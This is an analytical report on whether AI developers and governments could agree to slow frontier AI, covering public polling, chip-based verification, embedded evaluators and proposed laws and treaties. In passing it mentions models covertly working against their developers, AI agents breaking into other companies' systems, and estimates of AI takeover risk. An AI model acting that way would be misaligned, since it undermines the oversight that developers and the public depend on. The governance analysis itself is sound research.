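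Many people want both safety and the lead. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before staying ahead and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half must have given both answers. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which reviews 218 studies, concludes that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views on AI. The two answers in Quinnipiac's poll are consistent, though, because someone can consider competing important and safety more important. But asking voters to accept that China might take the lead is a weak test of how strongly they prioritize safety, because someone who would accept a better Chinese chatbot might not accept a Chinese superintelligence.

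How much Americans appear to care about leading in AI also depends on how pollsters group the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important. Another 34% called it somewhat important, so the figure would have been 77% if Pew had included them. Neither question mentioned safety. When AP-NORC asked about several priorities, about 8 in 10 people rated human control of AI as extremely or very important, compared with slightly under half for competing with China.

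The Pew survey also suggests one reason the threat of losing the lead has so little effect. Only 12% of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, and 36% thought China was ahead. People who think China is already ahead have less reason to fear losing the lead, although Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads by seven months.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of mentioning China, because the rest of the wording differs too. America's New Majority Project, a conservative political group, reports that the prospect of a Chinese lead reduces support for restrictions, although only a minority favors rapid development even then. Its poll asked people to weigh rapid American development against the "Chinese Communist Party" becoming the world leader, and "Chinese Communist Party" is a more alarming phrase than "China".

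An older experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested whether reading different messages about an arms race with China changed Americans' answers. Most messages changed little, but one about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for more U.S. investment in military AI by 27%. People who had not seen that message agreed about equally with investing more and with cooperating with China.

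### Bans and their alternatives

The other options in a question can matter even more than China. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters from panels that people sign up for to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
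|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved that AI more powerful than today's was safe. Most voters apparently prefer standards to a ban, and a ban to nothing. A supporter of a ban could accurately quote the 63%, and an opponent the 21%.

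This makes polls about a single proposal hard to interpret. In September 2026, 68% of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026). Some of them might have preferred milder rules but thought the bill better than nothing. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but those voters didn't necessarily support a permanent ban.

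The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Most opposition to "expert-level" AI was conditional, with 40% wanting a halt until the technology was proven safe and 17% wanting nobody to develop it at all.

Questions that ask people to agree with a statement also tend to get high levels of agreement, because some people agree with almost anything. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. When the institute instead asked voters to choose between required and voluntary reviews of the most capable models, 65% chose required reviews.

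Polls can give conflicting results on which age groups worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern about the speed of AI development among people under 30 than among those over 60. The surveys asked different questions, but sampling may also contribute to the conflict, since opt-in panels tend to be least reliable for young adults.

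### China and other countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and said which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The survey varied these features to measure how much each one affected people's preferences.

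Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072), although support there for regulating AI in general was among the highest. A Chinese citizen can want strict rules on AI without wanting it to develop more slowly, as China's policies suggest.

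The results are less encouraging for a treaty, because international rules were least popular in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% of American voters supported international coordination, but it asked about setting standards with allies, which would not restrain China.

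Other surveys suggest that people in China are more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, Chinese respondents rated statements about AI's benefits 5.24 out of 7 on average and statements about its risks 4.56. A University College London survey described Chinese attitudes as "strikingly positive", according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs*. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that 80% of the students surveyed expected AI to do more good than harm, but 85% wanted the government to regulate it.

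Lawfare warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value, because censors remove criticism the government dislikes. People may hide their doubts from pollsters, or may never have read the arguments that would give them doubts.

Wording affects answers in China too. Chinese respondents in *Beyond Killer Robots* agreed, at 5.49 out of 7, that machines must never decide whether people live or die without human control. They also rated an AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention 4.98 out of 7 for appropriateness. Some may have pictured the enemy units as drones rather than soldiers. Even so, a negotiator could learn little from broad support for "human control" about which weapons people would give up.

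### AI researchers and officials

Surveys of AI researchers are older and rarer. In a Pew survey of 1,013 experts who had written for or spoken at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, 56% worried that the United States would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to Communications of the ACM. Among the public, 58% did. The two groups often disagree about AI, so their agreement here is notable, but the question was about regulation, not speed.

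In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. The question assumed that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the fear of falling behind rivals. About 35% wanted slower progress, 27% the current rate and 38% faster progress. Many researchers therefore wanted faster progress for reasons unrelated to rivals, and an agreement between rivals to slow down would not have appealed to them. They answered before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so their views may have changed.

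The staff statement of July 2026 can't fill this gap because it is a petition, and its signers aren't a representative sample of employees. Nobody knows how many employees read it and decided not to sign.

There is even less evidence about officials. Researchers surveyed American local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and found that most supported government oversight, but local policymakers don't decide whether the country races with China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Senior officials and executives mostly belong to this group, so they may be less willing to slow down than polls of the public suggest.

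### What people think others want

If two rival governments are in a stag hunt, each is willing to hold back as long as the other does. They could still race because each underestimated the other's willingness to hold back, and a survey that corrected this mistake could stop them.

People often misjudge what others think about climate change. In 2024 Peter Andre and colleagues reported that 69% of people across 125 countries would give 1% of their income to fight it, but that people guessed only 43% of their compatriots would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) cites other research in which Americans underestimated support for climate policies by nearly half, and a study in which people overestimated some kinds of climate action.

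No published survey appears to have asked the equivalent question about AI. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which only 5% of respondents wanted advanced AI developed as quickly as possible, but around half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. The latter group was predicting what companies would do, not what other people wanted, and may have been right.

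It would be hard to get honest survey answers from Chinese and American officials, because each government gains from convincing its rival that it is willing to hold back. AI companies would be easier to study. Hassabis and Amodei have expressed conditional support for a pause, but they are only two people, and they were speaking in public. An independent pollster could survey a random sample of staff at each frontier developer anonymously, asking whether they would want their company to slow down if the others did, and if the others did not. The pollster could then ask them to guess how staff at rival companies had answered.

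## Whether compliance can be checked

Even if a survey showed that every frontier developer would slow down as long as the others did, each would still want to know whether the others had. Verification can give them that assurance without catching every breach, because it only has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a developer gains *G* if it cheats unseen and loses *L* if someone catches it. When the chance of detection is *p*, it can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*G* and lose *pL*, so cheating stops paying once

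*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a cheater who is caught loses three times what it would gain by going undetected, a chance of detection above 25% is enough to deter it. If it loses only a tenth of that gain, the chance has to be above about 91%, so weak penalties require very reliable checks.

Inspectors also have to find the breach before the cheat's lead becomes decisive, because after that nobody can punish the cheat and *L* falls to zero. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of finding a secret project. A project that needs six months has a 26% chance of being found, while one that needs three months has a 14% chance. If *L* is three times *G*, the inspectors would deter the six-month project but not the three-month one.

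Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones for months and they are relatively easy to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into an audit and a search. Auditors check that the declared uses of chips match their actual uses and that all computing time at known data centres is accounted for. Searchers look for undeclared data centres.

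### Finding the chips

Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory, because only a few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines that print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. Thieves might still steal some chips on the way.

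Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million untraced. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips.

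*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret key into a device close to the server. Exporters don't use this check yet, although the technology exists. Using it to enforce export controls would test it before a treaty had to rely on it.

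Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

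The importance of a small hidden site depends on which limit it could break. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with a calculation of how long each site would take to reach two possible caps on the total operations used in training. The calculation assumes that the chips never idle, so real training runs would take two or three times as long.

| Hidden H100s | What gives the site away | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
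|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost nothing | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Ordinary chillers | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very large cooling and power supply | 1 day | 4 months |

The treaty drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten review set caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If the cap were 10²⁵, someone could break the agreement in a few months using a site that satellites would probably miss. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ would require either a site large enough to attract attention or a long time.

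These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Records from electricity companies help a little, because data centres draw the same power day and night, but so do smelters and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have counted. A rival government could also refuse to hand over the records, or give the site its own generators.

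### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips have been used for. Much of the work on this builds on a scheme that Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. At random times, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights held on that chip and stores a hash of the copy. The hash is a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce, and it reveals nothing about the weights. The chip's owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The owner must then produce a training record that would have led to the hashed weights.

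Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, but inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of it. If the owner had faked a tenth of the pieces, repeating 22 of them would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. But the same training code doesn't give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a clever owner might hide faked work within that margin.

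Large training runs are much easier to catch than small ones, according to Shavit's figures. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month. If the run were the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, they would have to inspect about 24,300 chips a year. If it were 400 times as large, they would have to inspect only 60 a year, because many more of the company's chips would have taken part.

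Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors worldwide could detect training runs of about 10²⁵ operations, assuming there were 10 million chips. Today's 20 million chips would require about 470 inspectors if the chips were as fast as those he assumed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme has a large gap, however. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that owners let them monitor. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme needs.

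Devices outside the chips could fill part of this gap. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. If a data centre used enough electricity for 100 days of training but its owner declared only 60, the owner would have to explain the other 40. Engineers could add such devices to chips already in use. But a cheat could write code that wastes power or imitates permitted work, and nobody has yet shown how to detect this reliably.

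Some hardware could limit what chips do as well as report it. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed its licence, or might exchange data with other chips too slowly for large-scale training. Governments could abuse a remote off switch, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is doing can still insist on cutting its power. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a rule that allows only some work.

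Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. If three layers each had an independent 30% chance of catching a cheat, together they would have a 66% chance. Real layers would not be fully independent, though, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

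Only the last three layers are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on problems such as tamper-proof cases and trustworthy chip designs. Their summary gives no timeline or budget for this work, and Shavit describes his own scheme as a high-level design. His headcount of 232 inspectors suggests that staff would be cheap. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $70 million a year, roughly what METR raised in commitments over six months of 2026. The chips and devices would probably cost far more.

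### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project can report it without any new technology. If 200 people know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, because the government would imprison them or because they believe in the project, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 18%.

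It also falls to 18% if only 20 people know. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know, so recursive self-improvement would weaken one of the few methods ready now. An AI might conceivably report its developer, but a developer willing to cheat would train it not to.

### Evaluators inside companies

Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators monitor them from within, the first of three steps Amodei proposed in September. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

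METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes its terms, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

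| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Code, data, training results and models relevant to four agreed claims |
| What they may not see | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Material outside those claims, and some that OpenAI considers too sensitive |
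| Staff they may talk to | Employees in general | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can demand narrow redactions | OpenAI can withhold evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that evaluators who can talk freely with staff learn what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but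 concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

For collective restraint, what assessors examine matters as much as the access they get. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work is useful, but a competitor would learn little from it about whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to pause.

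However, outsiders with enough access can measure the pace of progress. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving came from a separate project, for which Anthropic supplied unreleased test scores and let METR interview researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the company had redacted what was driving the speedup partly because it might show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But two companies that wanted to slow down together might need only a yes or no from someone they both trusted. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was complying, if both allowed it.

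The evaluators' independence is still in doubt. Reuters notes that the companies choose their own evaluators, and reported earlier in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away, which a bank can't do with its examiners. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among his principles for AI legislation. A law requiring them would remove that choice in the United States, but it would not place evaluators inside Chinese developers, and China is unlikely to admit evaluators from an American non-profit.

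### Ways around the checks

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every eight months, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years, and a cheat could then build it at a site that satellites can't recognise. Governments could lower the cap each year, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do. Governments could also restrict research on algorithms, though such research is much harder to monitor. Counting chips might therefore support a slowdown of a year or two, which Amodei asked for in September, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

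Companies can also keep their best models to themselves. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but inspectors can check chips even if a company releases nothing. These checks are weakest for the later stages of training, when a company can make an existing model much more capable with relatively little extra computing. One of the treaty drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten review therefore sets a separate and much lower cap for those stages. To enforce it, inspectors would have to catch much smaller training runs, which by Shavit's figures means examining far more chips.

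A developer could also spread its training over many sites. A hundred containers with 100 chips each hold as many chips as a 10,000-chip data centre, but satellites would be almost useless for finding them because none looks unusual from above. Inspectors would have to depend on sales records and location checks. Training across distant sites used to be inefficient because the chips had to exchange so much data, but newer methods reduce the amount. Chip tracking still works in principle at any site, but it doesn't cover the million or so chips that may already be missing, or ordinary gaming chips.

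The oldest difficulty is that inspections expose secrets, as they did in Iraq. Several parts of these schemes are meant to prevent this. Hashes let inspectors confirm a record without reading it, and owners could send chips to a neutral site instead of admitting inspectors to a data centre. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its rivals, and METR's team there can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. States would worry more, because each would suspect the other of hiding spying equipment in the monitoring devices.

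### Which limits are easiest to check

A cap on large training runs is easier to check than a waiting period or a ban on AI-led research, because a large run needs chips, buildings and electricity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm, and that no comparable test shows whether an AI system will prove harmful. A cap lets inspectors check the size of a training run instead of judging whether the system is harmful, but it may forbid some harmless systems and permit some dangerous ones.

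To check whether a company observes a waiting period, such as the 14 days that Anthropic now leaves before it uses a new frontier model for research, somebody inside the company has to compare the date when training ended with the date when researchers first used the model. Evaluators with METR's level of access could probably make this comparison today. Satellites and power meters can't detect a violation, since the same chips would be running either way. A company could still get around the rule by declaring the model unfinished and using it in the meantime, so the rule would have to cover unfinished versions too.

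A ban on AI-led research would be the hardest to check, because the same model on the same chips can both write software for customers and design its successor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations, but leaves open which research an agreement should forbid. AI-led research would be difficult to define, because a company could have an employee approve every step its AI proposed and call the work human-led. A limit on how many chips a developer may give to AI agents for research would be easier to check, because inspectors could count the chips if they could tell them from the ones serving customers.

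## Agreements and their enforcement

Inspections deter cheating only if violators are punished, so an agreement has to specify who punishes them. It also has to specify whom it binds, what it limits, when the limit begins, and what happens if someone refuses to join. Proposals range from a company's promise to help its rival to a threat to bomb data centres.

### Conditional promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a trailing developer with this attitude would have no enmity, meaning it wouldn't mind the leader winning, so the leader could take every precaution. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival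 was close and whether it was careful enough to deserve help. The promise also doesn't cover rivals that OpenAI considers careless, and those are the rivals developers race hardest against.

Other promises are to slow down if competitors do. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company said this would require agreement from several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries. Anthropic offered few specifics beyond a loose comparison with missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

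If three AI companies each sincerely promise to stop once the other two have stopped, all three can keep racing forever without breaking their word. Many treaties avoid this problem by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The three companies could similarly sign a contract that takes effect only once all three have signed. No company would have to stop first, because those that signed early would not be bound until the last one signed. But a single refusal would block the contract, and American companies might not dare to sign it without an exemption from antitrust law.

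### A speed limit or a ban

A national law can bind companies that would never have signed an agreement. Amodei's essay of November 2026 sets out five principles for such a law, summarised in Common Dreams (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new model to help build more capable successors. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing.

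A government agency could extend the waiting period considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. A 60-day wait would limit a chain of models to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day rule. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, still considers this too fast, and told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

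That summer, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, suggested a stricter version as one option in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, which would allow at most one or two generations a year. The rule would be a small burden if AI did not speed up research much, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to oppose it. Companies would also tend to release new models to the public before they could use them for research.

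Another of the group's options would limit how companies use their chips. Companies might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the research done with the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and then give the results to its competitors.

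Amodei's fifth principle requires somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to do this reliably, so dangerous development might be approved and continue. The AI Futures Project had earlier called a limit on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal system, though it warned that governments might run one badly. Its example allows each company a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover per month. With three companies, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group considers this an improvement because, in the same example, it puts the risk at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed.

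A bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed in September 2026 would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban AI from building AI. Companies would need a federal charter and could lose both the charter and their technology. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison.

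What Sanders and Casar's bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed humans across most domains. A court could find that some current models already meet the broader definition, and the department would then have to supervise their destruction. Casar evidently intends the narrower definition, since he says nobody is coming to take away people's ChatGPT.

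The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats then won the midterm elections, which may help both proposals, but President Trump can veto either, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic wants a strong law. He proposes testing this by writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

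Neither law would bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up because it would have less to copy. If China got close, the United States could speed up again. A national law can therefore provide perhaps a year for alignment research, which is the least that Amodei wants.

### A treaty or a shared project

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, want a halt that could last decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for such a halt. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), draws on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

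The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models. The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limit useless.

Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about two years to reach the banned level. But they would reach 10²² operations in about a week, so developers could secretly use small groups of chips for runs that need approval.

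The United States and China would govern the treaty through an executive council that could add other members. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join for security and access to AI, and propose sanctions on those that don't. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and forgoing useful AI, and that the political will for it does not exist.

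Governments could instead build advanced AI together. Under the Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023, a single shared laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop it. The members would share the prize, which reduces enmity, and would not have to race each other. Each would also have its own staff in the laboratory, so a breakthrough there would be harder to hide. But the members would still have to stop all work outside it, which takes the same inspections as a treaty. Scher and colleagues reject joint development because they think that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that an international team wouldn't either.

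### Threatening sabotage

Some proposals try to restrain rivals without requiring them to trust each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage its project by secretly spoiling a training run or attacking data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the superpowers are already in this position.

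Deterrence needs a clear red line, however, and AI development may not have one. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a state would have to infer a rival's bid for dominance from spies' reports, chip purchases and expert opinion. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival makes such a bid, and that spies notice 90% of bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 27% of alarms would then be real. A government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a project that was not a bid for dominance, while one that waited for certainty might act too late.

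A state whose training run fails also has to work out why. The cause could be sabotage by a rival, sabotage by a third country trying to start a quarrel, or a bug. If the state mistakes sabotage for a bug, it will try again, and the sabotage will have deterred nothing. If it blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against one that did not attack it.

Open attacks are easier to attribute but more likely to start a war, especially if the data centre also serves the armed forces. The threat of attack may encourage states to bury or scatter their data centres. Their rivals would then have a reason to strike before the data centres became too hard to destroy.

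*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, describes a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts, in which American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its "Plan A" makes frontier research public and places each country's new chips where the other can destroy them, a threat both countries agree to in advance. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

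Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains how the United States and China could enforce an agreement on AI. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and the chips in them would stop working unless China kept sending them a coded message. China's data centres would be in Canada, and the United States would control their chips in the same way. If either country caught the other cheating, it could destroy the other's chips without attacking the other's homeland. Chip factories and robots would have to be equally exposed, because otherwise a country that cheated could quickly rebuild.

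The plan thus deals fairly well with the danger of attacking a rival's homeland, but a country that punished a cheat would still suffer enormous losses. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, and perhaps of most of its industry. China might prefer to join the race. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the punishment without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a malfunction could trigger the punishment, which was also a risk with the Soviet "dead hand".

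The two countries would also need a way to settle disputes before anyone destroyed anything. At one point in the scenario, they disagree about a new training method, and their presidents shout at and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that no government would expose its economy to a rival on those terms. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one and invited critics to suggest a better procedure.

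Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes a bargaining problem that better inspections can't solve, because the United States and China disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

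### If a third country stays out

The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Binds | Limits | Begins | Enforcer | If someone stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | OpenAI | Competition with a trusted rival | When the rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Other developers race on |
| Amodei's law | Frontier developers in the US | Unsafe models, and new models' use in AI research | When a model is much more capable or reaches a threshold | Government agency | The US relies on its lead and export controls |
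| Sanders–Casar bill | Everyone in the US | Superintelligence, and advanced AI until rules exist | At once | New department and the courts | The US seeks treaties and uses export controls |
| MIRI's treaty | Member states | Large training runs and some research | At once | Coalition led by the US and China | Sanctions, or stronger measures |
| Shared project | Member states | Frontier work outside the project | At once | The members | An outside project could restart the race |
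| MAIM | No formal members | Bids for dominance | When a rival sees a bid | Any rival | The threat applies anyway |
| Plan A | The US and China first | Rapid self-improvement and secret research | When the deal starts | Each side, by destroying chips | Each new power complicates the threat |

Most of the proposals depend on what the last column describes. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. Suppose countries A and B cap their AI development, and C, which is 24 months behind, does not join. A and B plan to resume once C is within six months of them. At its normal speed, C gets there in 18 months. If chip controls and the lack of new models to copy halve its speed, it takes three years.

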